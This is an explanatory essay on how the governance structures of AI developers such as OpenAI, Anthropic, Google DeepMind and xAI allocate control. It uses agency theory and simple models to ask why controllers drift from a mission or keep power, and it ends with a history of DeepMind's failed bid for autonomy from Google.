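# Governance structures of AI developers: how controlling bodies' incentives can be kept aligned with their mission

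## Who controls an AI company, and how can a controller be bound to a mission?

A company's governance structure is the set of legal arrangements that determine who chooses its leaders, who can overrule them and who receives its profits. Most companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are governed much like other technology businesses, but a few, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are not. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and a nonprofit foundation still appoints the directors of the business that grew out of it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lets a trust elect most of its board, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company. Both companies state a mission, meaning a public purpose distinct from profit. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds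 of work) benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

Such arrangements can fail because the people given power have no reason to use it, or because founders and investors withhold it or take it back once the company becomes valuable. Both failures depend on a few points of company law.

### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

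Shareholders own a company's stock but do not run the company. They elect a board of directors and vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter (the company's founding document). The board chooses the chief executive, sets their pay and approves major decisions. The chief executive hires the managers and makes the daily decisions, including, at an AI developer, most of those about what a model learns to do and when it goes on sale.

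When Anthropic introduced its trust, it listed the ways this setup makes directors answer to shareholders. Shareholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breach of fiduciary duty, the legal duty of loyalty and care that comes with the post. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors grow richer as the share price rises. Nobody else can elect, remove or sue directors, including customers and members of the public who think a model is dangerous. Lawyers dispute how far directors may favour outsiders over shareholders, but Anthropic's point holds either way, because only shareholders can punish directors.

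The power to appoint directors is therefore the main means of control. A shareholder who wants a model held back cannot instruct the engineers or, as a rule, the chief executive. With enough votes, though, the shareholder can replace the directors, and the new directors can replace the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, insist on board seats when they invest. Investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, pay, budgets and the decision to sell the company. Founders who raise money on these terms can end up owning very little of their company. At the start-up NetScaler, one venture firm eventually held 60 percent and the founder 3 percent, according to a court ruling cited in the paper.

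A controlling body is the person or group that can appoint and remove a majority of a company's directors, or otherwise make its main decisions. This definition describes legal power, which does not guarantee obedience. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as they had the legal right to do. Nearly 670 of the company's 700 employees threatened to leave, and five days later Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

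### Votes and money

Company law allows control of a company to be separated from a financial stake in it. Control rights are the power to vote, appoint directors or block decisions. Economic rights are rights to a share of the profits, or of the company's value when someone buys it. An ordinary share carries both, but a charter can create shares that carry only one.

Suppose a company has 1,000 ordinary shares, each with one vote and an equal claim on profits. It also has one special share with no claim on profits, to which the charter gives 50.1 percent of all votes. The special share must then carry about 1,004 votes against the other 1,000. If a buyer pays $10 million for the company, each ordinary share receives $10,000 and the special share receives nothing. Yet its holder wins every vote that needs a simple majority. Nor can the company dilute that holder by selling more stock. If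 it issues another 1,000 ordinary shares, the special share's votes rise to about 2,008 and its proportion stays at 50.1 percent. (Had the charter fixed the number at 1,004 votes, the proportion would have fallen to a third.)

Anthropic has a share like this. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling stock to the public, describes a single Class F share held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on matters put to stockholders generally, and no economic rights. Class N stock has the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, but no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic (2026) announced the close of the offering on 20 November. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, Amazon then held about 14.6 percent of the company's stock and Google about 13.4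 percent, in Class N shares.

Even so, the founders' share elects only three of the seven directors on Anthropic's board. The trust elects the other four through its own share, Class T, which also has no economic rights. Control can be divided by subject as well as by quantity, so one holder may choose most of the directors while another decides the questions that go to a general vote.

Even specialists confuse economic rights with control rights. OpenAI's foundation has an economic stake of 26 percent of the company's stock, but it appoints every member of the company's board, according to Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University. By that measure, it has kept its main means of control. Yet Ebrahim writes that the foundation, with 26 percent of the stock, has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

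Separating control from economic rights lets a developer raise very large sums from investors without handing them the board. A controller without economic rights isn't tempted by profit, but it also lacks one reason to pay attention, because it doesn't lose money when it chooses directors badly, as ordinary shareholders do.

### Legal forms that can carry a mission

A nonprofit is a corporation without shareholders. It may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but it may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Ebrahim notes that board members of tax-exempt charities cannot take a share of the earnings. Because no shareholders elect the board, sitting directors commonly choose their own successors. A nonprofit may also own a for-profit business and let outside investors share in that business's profits, as OpenAI did in 2019. The ban on distribution removes a motive for abandoning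 the mission but does not give directors a motive to pursue it, and no voters can replace directors who are harmless but ineffective.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with shareholders. Under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates how this differs from an ordinary company with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that its directors, as directors of an ordinary company, would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.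 The directors of a PBC could have weighed that objection against the price.

The law lets directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) decide how much weight to give the public interest. A board that considered the public and then sold to the highest bidder would very probably have met its duty. Anthropic acknowledged this when explaining why it also wanted a trust, saying that the PBC form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. Only shareholders may sue over how directors balance these interests. There is also little experience with PBCs of Anthropic's size. Those that were publicly traded before Anthropic's listing, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

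In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, the beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust under Delaware law with the same purpose as the company, and its power comes from the Class T share. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This form is attractive because it gives votes to people who gain nothing from the company's profits, but it has no beneficiaries, who would normally monitor the trustees.

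Stock with unequal votes, often called dual-class stock, is by far the most common of these devices, and on its own it has nothing to do with a mission. Founders and other insiders typically receive 10 or even 20 votes per share, while outside investors get one, according to Fortune (2026). With ten votes per share, founders need only a little over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1 percent, to outvote all the other holders together. Issuing stock with no votes lets them keep control with an even smaller portion of the total shares. By Morningstar's figures, non-voting Class C shares make up around 45 percent of the share capital of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

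Supporters of stock with unequal voting rights say it lets founders pursue a long-term plan, while critics say it makes them less accountable. Big investors have opposed it for years, yet it has become more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that, from 1980 on, technology companies with unequal votes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. Founders may manage better when they have more control, but it is equally possible that only the most sought-after companies can get investors to accept such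 terms. The figures measure returns to shareholders, not commitment to a mission, which a founder with secure control can serve or ignore.

### Why a contract is not enough

A company can write its mission into binding promises and let the courts enforce them. This works for promises a judge can check against the record, such as paying investors no more than a fixed multiple of their money or notifying a trust before a merger. The decisions that matter most to an AI developer's mission can seldom be checked this way.

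Rules for when to delay a new model are hard to write in advance. A clause against releasing "dangerous" models needs a test for danger, and the drafters can name only the tests they know. The next model may be dangerous in a way that nobody has thought to test for, or may fail an old test for reasons that no longer matter. The drafters would also have to settle how long a delay should last, what would end it, and how to allow for competitors. If a less careful company is about to release something similar, a delay may protect no one, and the developer would lose revenue that could have paid for safety research. Anthropic has argued that its safety research depends on building frontier models (the most capable of their time) and on the commercial success that helps to pay for them. That argument is convenient for a company with a product to sell, but it may still be right in some cases, and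 nobody can know in advance which ones.

Economists call an agreement that leaves such cases open an incomplete contract, and they call the right to decide those cases a residual right of control. A longer contract leaves fewer cases open, but it still leaves some. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is a fair example of how much a contract can specify. Ebrahim reports that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not finances, on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the foundation's board has powers that could include halting a release. Someone must still judge whether a question is one of safety and whether the risk is large enough to act on.

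A court would struggle to review that judgement afterwards. Benefit to humanity has no agreed measure, as profit does, so directors who released a harmful model could usually point to some good they had expected from it. A serious accident with an AI system might also do the most harm to people who never deal with the company, and they cannot bargain with it over that harm as customers, workers and suppliers can. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for departing from the usual rules, which it says serve outsiders worse as a company's effects on them grow.

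People bound by a mission statement may also be able to reword it. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its filing for 2024 omits both "safely" and the phrase about returns. Ebrahim takes this as a signal that profit now ranks above safety. The edit alone is weak evidence for that, since the newer wording closely follows OpenAI's 2018 charter and the company still writes about safety elsewhere.

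Forbidding all changes would not solve the problem, because the first version of an unusual structure is likely to contain mistakes. The designers of Anthropic's trust wanted it to be hard to undo but possible to correct, so they allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But anyone who can change the controller's powers holds some of the control, so the same problem applies to them. At every level, someone has to be trusted with a decision that cannot be specified in advance. The law can bind that person only indirectly, through how they are chosen, what they stand to gain from the position and who can remove them.

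### Who controls the main developers

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two large American developers in which a body with a mission appoints most of the directors. OpenAI's foundation kept that power through the 2025 restructuring, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) shows that it also has a large financial stake in the company. Anthropic's trust elects the majority of the board, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

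At the other three, founders hold control through their stock. Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns his AI company, xAI. Under the terms in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of its ten-vote shares can elect most of the board. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put Musk's share of the voting power at more than 82 percent when the company lists.

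| Developer (December 2026) | Controlling body | Means of control | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | Appoints all directors of the company, a PBC | Nearly the same people sat on both boards in early 2026, by Ebrahim's account |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust, alongside the seven co-founders | Trust elects four of seven directors; founders hold 50.1% of the general vote | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust, on Mowshowitz's reading |
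| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through its founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Ten-vote Class B shares | The two founders need to vote together |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Ten-vote Class B shares, which elect most of the board | Depends on his keeping most of the Class B votes |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, founder and chief executive | Ten-vote Class B shares | No outside body appoints directors |

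## Why would a controller drift from the mission or refuse to give up power?

Developers usually promise to put a mission first while they are small, but they have to keep that promise once they are worth a great deal. Agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who make decisions on behalf of others, helps explain why that is hard. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the theory its best-known form in 1976, with the example of an owner who runs a company and sells some of its shares. After the sale, the owner still gets all the pleasure of a lavish office but pays only part of its cost, so even an honest owner tends to make the office more lavish.

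The theory assumes that the people who bear the cost, normally shareholders, can notice and object. No such group exists for a mission to benefit humanity, so it is harder to hold a founder to the mission, and harder still to give the mission's appointed guardians a reason to do their job.

### What control is worth

In 1988 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart distinguished the returns that all shareholders receive from the private benefits of control, which go only to whoever is in charge. These benefits include perks and favourable deals with the controller's other businesses, but also influence, status and the power to carry out one's own plans. The head of a leading AI developer helps to decide how a powerful technology develops, and some people would not give that up for any amount of money. Lucian Bebchuk added in 1999 that when these benefits are large, founders tend to lock up control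 from the start, because a rival could otherwise take it by buying enough votes.

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, worked out how the temptation depends on the size of the controller's shareholding. Suppose a decision gives the controller a private benefit B and lowers the company's value by ΔV. A controller who owns a fraction α of the company bears only αΔV of that loss, and so comes out ahead whenever

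αΔV < B, which is the same as ΔV < B/α.

If B is $100 million, a controller with 25 percent of the shares gains from any such decision that costs the company less than $400 million. With 5 percent, the limit is $2 billion. The limit rises faster as the stake shrinks. Going from 30 to 25 percent raises it by about $67 million, while going from 10 to 5 percent raises it by $1 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel apply the inequality to a founder who stays on as chief executive after ceasing to be the best person for the job, acquisitions made to make the company bigger, and the refusal of a good takeover offer.

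Managers of a company with scattered shareholders usually own little of it, but they can lose their jobs. A majority owner's job is secure, but that owner bears most of the losses from their own mistakes. A founder with 5 percent of the shares and most of the votes faces neither restraint. The studies that Bebchuk and Kastiel cite mostly link a wide gap between votes and shares to lower company value.

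One of their examples of a private benefit, the satisfaction of moving the world in a direction the controller favours, fits a mission-led company awkwardly. By that definition, a founder who delays a dangerous model at a cost of $2 billion resembles one who overpays for a newspaper to gain a voice in politics, because both spend other people's money on something they care about. The smaller the founder's stake, the less either choice costs them. A founder with 5 percent bears $100 million of the cost of the delay, while one with 25 percent would bear $500 million. A small stake therefore weakens a controller's incentive to pursue profit, but whether that helps the mission depends on what the controller wants instead.

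### What a handover would cost

A handover is a transfer of control from owners, founders or managers to a body charged with the mission. A simple model gives a sense of what it asks of them. Take a controller who owns a share s of a company worth V, and who values being in charge at B. They expect the new body's caution to cost the company a fraction c of its value. If they give away both their shares and their control, they lose

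sV + B.

If they give up control and keep the shares, they lose

scV + B,

because they still own the shares, which are worth less under more cautious management. With s at 20 percent and c at 10 percent, the sums come out as follows for a young company and for the same company after it has grown a hundredfold.

| | V = $1 billion, B = $20 million | V = $100 billion, B = $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
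| Gives up shares and control | $220 million | $22 billion |
| Gives up control, keeps shares | $40 million | $4 billion |

Controllers who keep their shares when they hand over control avoid more than four-fifths of the cost, which is a good reason to let founders and investors retain an economic interest. But keeping the shares removes the same fraction of the cost at both company sizes. Success makes the handover harder only if the controller's reasons for completing it strengthen more slowly than the company grows.

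Suppose a founder would sacrifice up to $100 million to put the company under mission-led control. They would hand over control and keep their shares if the company were worth less than $2.5 billion, but would give up both only if it were worth less than about $455 million. At $100 billion they would do neither, even though they cared about the mission just as much.

Assuming a fixed sum may be too pessimistic, because someone with $20 billion may not much mind losing a tenth of it, and the mission may seem more pressing once the company's models are powerful. But B need not matter less as a founder gets richer. Running the company may matter to them more than ever, even when another billion dollars no longer does.

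The model also suggests why founders make such promises so readily. Suppose the young company is worth $1 billion because it has a 1 percent chance of becoming worth $100 billion and will otherwise fail. A promise to hand over control after success then costs the founder, on average, 1 percent of $4 billion, or $40 million. If the company succeeds, keeping the promise costs the full $4 billion. An early promise that the founder can later revoke is therefore weak evidence of what they will do, but an irreversible early handover is valuable because the founder makes it while its expected cost is still low.

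In the example, the $4 billion that remains after the founder keeps the shares is half lost profit and half B. The lost profit depends on what the founder expects of the new body. If they think it will cost the company 5 percent of its value in normal times, with a one in twenty chance of destroying it altogether, the expected loss is already close to 10 percent. A founder who watched OpenAI nearly lose its staff in 2023 might put the chance higher. They also remain a large shareholder with a reason to oppose every costly delay. (A cap on returns would weaken that reason for anyone who had already reached it.)

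How much of a controller's loss is profit and how much is B depends on their ownership stake. A founder whose stake has fallen to 2 percent through repeated fundraising would lose only $200 million in profit from caution but all $2 billion of B, so letting them keep their shares would remove little of the remaining obstacle. A parent company that owns the whole developer, as Google owns DeepMind, would lose $10 billion in profit plus B.

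Letting the founder stay on as chief executive might preserve some of B, but it cannot preserve all of it, because the handover transfers control only if the new body can dismiss the chief executive.

### Drift without a decision to drift

A company can also drift from its mission while the same people stay in charge. Mission drift is a gradual shift of an organisation's decisions away from its stated purpose. In 2017, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called the kind that markets cause "amoral drift". The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), written after OpenAI's crisis.

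The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) describes how Hart and Zingales think companies drift from their mission. Suppose a public company spends heavily on safety and its shares trade at $100. A bidder who plans to cut that spending offers $110. A shareholder with 100 shares may prefer the careful company, but they gain $1,000 by selling, and their shares will almost never decide the outcome. If others reason the same way, the bidder takes over and cuts the spending, even if most shareholders preferred the careful company. Directors who foresee this will cut the spending themselves to raise the share price above what a bidder would pay. Many directors also believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value, so drift can happen even without a bidder.

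Hart and Zingales suggest several protections, including shares with extra votes, charter clauses and entrenched boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power from ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same and so guarded against the wrong people. Both gave large interests in future profits to employees and suppliers they could not do without, whom the paper calls "superstakeholders". An engineer with $5 million in stock would lose $500,000 if mission-led control cost the company a tenth of its value. The engineer may have no vote on the matter but can leave for a competitor. A supplier of computing power can be just as hard to replace.

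*Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (Board Agenda, 2023) quotes Tallarita as saying that a company serious about its social purpose must "constrain the power of both investors and executives". The superstakeholder argument implies that even these limits would not be enough, because no charter can force several hundred engineers to stay.

The main evidence for superstakeholders is OpenAI's staff revolt, but the employees may not have acted only for money. Their open letter, which Fan and Nguyen quote, accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". Many of them may have meant it, although the letter hardly rules out money as a motive, since people seldom mention their stock in an open letter. Loyalty, money and doubts about the board all gave employees reason to revolt, so we cannot tell from this one episode how much each mattered. The theory explains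 why pressure towards profit would persist after shareholders lose their votes, but it does not establish that profit must always override a mission.

### Should the guardian have a financial stake?

Controllers who have no interest in profit may also drift from the mission or refuse to give up power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) uses "guardians" for self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission, and describes them as "agents without principals". A company cannot tie guardians' bonuses to their benefit to society, because that benefit has no agreed measure, and nobody else can reward or punish them on society's behalf.

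People usually worry that guardians with no financial reason to act will do too little, because founders, investors and staff with stock press them constantly and resisting earns them nothing. Fried and Reiter think they may also do too much. At Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, independent directors with a social mission quarrelled with the parent company, Unilever, over sales in Israel. The quarrel cost Unilever's investors billions, and the sales the directors had tried to end became permanent. Fried and Reiter see OpenAI's dismissal of Altman similarly. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, but they show that guardians sometimes act drastically without a financial reason to do so.

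A financial stake can make a guardian less passive, because someone who owns shares has a reason to read the reports, question the managers and replace the bad ones. But shares reward attention to the company's value, so they serve the mission only where a danger to the public is also a danger to the company. They would give a guardian a reason to watch for a security failure that might drive customers away, but not for a harm to strangers who will never buy the product or win a lawsuit.

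In every other case, a financial stake gives a guardian a reason to oppose caution. If delaying a model costs the company $5 billion, a guardian who owns 0.1% of it loses $5 million by voting for the delay. Few people can ignore that, and those who try may still find the arguments against the delay a little more convincing than they otherwise would.

An institution can hold the stake instead of individuals, as OpenAI's foundation does. The foundation owns 26 percent of the stock, so it would bear $1.3 billion of the same loss. Its directors would be less tempted to avoid the loss because they could not have kept the money themselves. But they could have spent it on charitable causes, and a director who believes in those causes may come to regard the company's growth as part of the mission.

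Guardians with no stake escape this pull, but they may not put in the work that such a decision needs. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen finding that foundation-owned companies do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". So pride or a sense of duty can apparently motivate some of the attention that money motivates elsewhere. The chapter expresses doubt that Anthropic's trustees will come to feel that way on one-year terms. But short terms have the advantage of giving trustees less time to grow loyal to the managers they are supposed to check.

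Fear of removal may also discipline guardians, who, like founders, enjoy private benefits of control, including status and a say in important decisions. The stockholder supermajorities that can change the powers of Anthropic's trust can also abolish it, a power Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that this power restrains guardians because "they don't want to be thrown out". He expects them to push the company in their preferred direction but to back off when investors strongly object.

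But investors hold that switch, and they have no reason to use it on guardians who neglect the mission profitably. Fried and Reiter accept that the switch makes guardians less likely to overreach and more likely to do too little. Which error is worse depends on the product. Overreach at an ice cream company mostly hurts its owners, while a failure to act at an AI developer could hurt many other people.

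On the whole, the argument favours guardians with no personal stake in the company's profits, since a stake would make them attend to profits rather than the mission. It leaves open how to make guardians without a stake attentive. Choosing conscientious people is only a partial answer because, as Fried points out, the structure has to work for decades, under successors who are not yet known.

### The case for holding on

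The handover model so far treats a refusal to give up control as a matter of money and personal advantage. A controller may also refuse because they think the mission is safer with them. To allow for this, let W be the value the controller places on what the handover would do for the mission. They hand over control, keeping their shares, if

W > scV + B.

A controller who expects the new body to serve the mission badly has a negative W, and would refuse to give up power even if they owned no shares and did not enjoy being in charge.

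That expectation can be reasonable. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani, whom Bebchuk and Kastiel cite among the defenders of founder control, argue that a talented founder may need secure control to carry out their own strategy. They write about returns to investors, but the argument also applies to a mission, where outsiders have even less evidence for judging whether a plan is working. The founder of an AI developer has probably thought about the technology every day for years, while the guardians may have other jobs and depend on the company's managers for most of what they know.

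The record of guardians gives founders further reason to doubt them. If Fried and Reiter are right, OpenAI's directors damaged the cause of safety by trying to defend it, because several safety-minded researchers later left. Two of those who left, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, founded their own AI companies, and neither gave guardians power over the new company. Sutskever had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. They may have concluded that guardians do not work, or liked being in charge, or both, but we cannot tell from their choice alone.

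Anthropic argues that commercial success pays for safety research. A developer that falls behind would also attract fewer good researchers and have less influence over competitors and governments. Fried and Reiter note that if only one or two companies have guardians, the rest will rush to take the profitable opportunities those companies abandon, so the public gains little. If these arguments are right, some of what looks like mission drift serves the mission, and a controlling body that sacrificed growth too readily would be failing at its job.

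The weakness of this argument is that it always supports releasing the next model, whether the company is worth $1 billion or $100 billion. A developer that sincerely follows it may therefore behave exactly like one that has drifted. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company that is losing allies in the AI safety movement that helped to create it. We would expect such a split if Anthropic had drifted, but also if it had correctly judged that influence requires growth and its old allies disagreed.

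Some actions reveal more about a founder's motives than a declaration of good intentions. A founder could say in advance what the influence is for, and under what conditions the company would give up revenue to use it. They could name a date or an event after which control will pass to someone else. Or they could give away their shares but keep the votes. In the example, that would cost them $20 billion, so it would be strong evidence that they were not keeping control for the money, though they might still be keeping it for the status.

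Even a sincere founder can be wrong, and nobody is well placed to judge whether they are indispensable. Bebchuk and Kastiel argued earlier that the advantages of a founder's leadership tend to fade in the years after a company goes public, while the disadvantages of being unable to remove the founder grow. Fried's warning about unknown successors also applies, because founders lose interest, change their minds and die, and confidence in one person's judgement is no reason to trust whoever holds the votes next.

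## Why did Google not hand over control of DeepMind?

DeepMind's founders spent about six years asking Google, which owned the laboratory, to give up control of it. Google discussed several versions of the idea but ended the talks in 2021 without accepting any. Demis Hassabis, the founder who led DeepMind, chose to rely on his influence inside Google instead. He has not run the laboratory since August 2026.

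### The terms of the 2014 sale

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Google bought it in January 2014 for about $600 million. According to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), Hassabis had enough cash to stay independent but wanted Google's money and computing power, and he spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would give him both and let him keep control. The founders sought an oversight board for the technology and limits on its military use.

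A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drafted by senior London barristers. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind created it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this description of its terms comes from one anonymous source.

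Even on that account, the board's power would begin only once DeepMind had built AGI, and someone would first have to decide that it had. Google also made the agreement with a company it was about to own. Unless the founders had signed in their own right, only DeepMind could have sued to enforce it, and Google could replace DeepMind's directors. Nobody seems to have tried to enforce the agreement. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, has written that the ethics board met once, informally, in 2015, and that the companies then effectively abandoned it.

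### From an Alphabet unit to a "global interest company"

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent company, Alphabet, which could hold other businesses alongside Google. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become one of them, as the self-driving car unit Waymo soon did. People familiar with the effort say that Alphabet executives, including the finance chief Ruth Porat, opposed it, arguing that AI was too strategic to separate from Google and that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google.

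The founders then asked for more, in a plan code-named Project Mario. Much of the detail comes from Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). One proposal was a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. A majority required five of the nine votes, so in a dispute between DeepMind and Alphabet, either side would have needed the support of two independents to win. The independents would therefore have decided such disputes, provided that Alphabet could not replace them when it disliked their votes.

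Another proposal was to turn DeepMind into what the founders called a "global interest company". This fits a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, that the founders had sought a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told staff that they planned to break away from Google. They had also arranged outside funding in case they had to leave. Google returned their proposed terms with changes marked, and the talks dragged on. Several people have separately described the 2017 announcement, but the split of board seats, the outside funding and the marked-up reply rest on Mallaby's account.

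A walk-out would have been expensive. Hodson reports that DeepMind spent £200 million on staff in 2017, so five years of pay at that rate would have cost £1 billion, not including computers. The founders would also have left their existing technology with Google. Investors who put in billions would probably have wanted board seats or a path to profit, which would have recreated the problem the founders were trying to escape. Still, the threat to leave gave them some leverage, because many researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google.

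Google was meanwhile taking over parts of DeepMind's work. It created a health division in November 2018, and five days later news broke that the division would absorb DeepMind Health, which Suleyman ran. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services. DeepMind said everyone had agreed to the merger and that no hospital contract would move without the hospital's consent, but the news angered many of the health unit's employees.

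In late April 2021 Hassabis told staff on a video call that the effort to win a more autonomous structure was over. The founders had wanted outsiders to check Google, but he said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

### What Google would have kept

Google would have given up much more under some proposals than under others. Singh (2021), summarising the Journal's report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds a partial spin-out to the list. The second column below follows mostly from the legal form of each proposal. For example, a nonprofit has no shares for Google to hold.

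| Proposal | Google's economic interest | Who would have had the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Separate unit within Alphabet | Full ownership, through Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Board of three, three and three | Full ownership was possible, since board seats and shares are separable | The independents, when the two sides disagreed |
| Partial spin-out | Whatever shares Alphabet did not give up | Whoever held most of the votes |
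| Nonprofit-type company | No shares, only contracts such as a licence to use the technology | The new company's board |
| Walk-out | The old company and its technology, but nothing in the new one | The founders and their backers |

Alphabet would have kept full ownership of the separate unit and given up little control, but its executives still refused. Alphabet could also have kept every share under the board of nine. If keeping an economic interest were enough to make an owner give up control, Alphabet should have accepted one of these two arrangements.

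Handing over control was difficult because DeepMind's value to Google did not show up in DeepMind's profits. Its British filings for the five years to 2024 show revenue of more than $7.8 billion, all of it from other parts of Alphabet. Suppose a DeepMind model adds $5 billion a year to the profits of Google's search business, and Google pays DeepMind $1 billion for it. The other $4 billion never reaches DeepMind's accounts. If an independent board moved the researchers from search to biology, Google could lose that $4 billion while still owning every DeepMind share. In the handover model, the $4 billion counts as a benefit of control, so keeping the shares would not compensate Google for losing it.

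A licence would have covered part of this gap by guaranteeing Google the use of whatever DeepMind invented, but it would not have let Google decide what DeepMind should invent or how soon. This makes Porat's objection that DeepMind had only one customer easier to understand. Waymo could sell rides to the public and send the profit to Alphabet, whereas DeepMind was useful to Alphabet mainly because Google could direct its work.

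### The reasons on each side

*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) reports that Google told DeepMind a nonprofit-style structure made no sense given how much it had invested. DeepMind had lost £282 million in 2017 and £477 million in 2019, on top of the purchase price. Past spending alone is a weak reason to refuse, because refusing would not recover the money. But DeepMind would have needed hundreds of millions of pounds more every year, and few owners would pay that without a say in how it was spent.

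The founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. People who know Hassabis say he believed that only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could develop it responsibly. They also say he thought he was the scientist best placed to do so, which gave him a less selfless reason to want independence. On the nine-member board, his side would have had as many seats as Google, which funded DeepMind.

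The founders' conduct towards outside overseers was mixed. Suleyman had set up a panel of independent reviewers for the health unit, but one of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought it was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. Hodson reports that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. (DeepMind had no recollection of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken expected.) Around 2019, according to people familiar with the episode, an OpenAI executive proposed that whichever laboratory came close to AGI should tell the other so that the two could work together. Hassabis preferred to proceed independently. Both episodes suggest that the founders were more willing to seek checks on Google than to accept checks on themselves, though neither proves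 that they would have ignored independent directors.

Google was reluctant to give up control of DeepMind from the start. Alphabet's executives had already called AI too strategic when Hassabis first asked for a separate unit. DeepMind's fame then grew during the talks, with its victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and its work on protein structures from 2018. This timing only partly supports the explanation that DeepMind had become too valuable to let go, because Google never promised a handover that DeepMind's success then made it unwilling to complete. The founders could not insist on one because they had already sold the shares that would have let them do so.

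### Influence instead of a structure

Hassabis came to think he had been working on the wrong problem. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he has said, and he has described redirecting energy from the "trustless negotiation" with Google to building real trust. An executive whom the owner trusts can shape many decisions that no contract provides for, and can do so before a dispute reaches a board.

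For a while this worked well for Hassabis. In 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined lab. He gained authority over far more of Google's AI than an independent DeepMind would have had. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, writes that Hassabis demanded and won still more control after Google's image generator failed embarrassingly in 2024.

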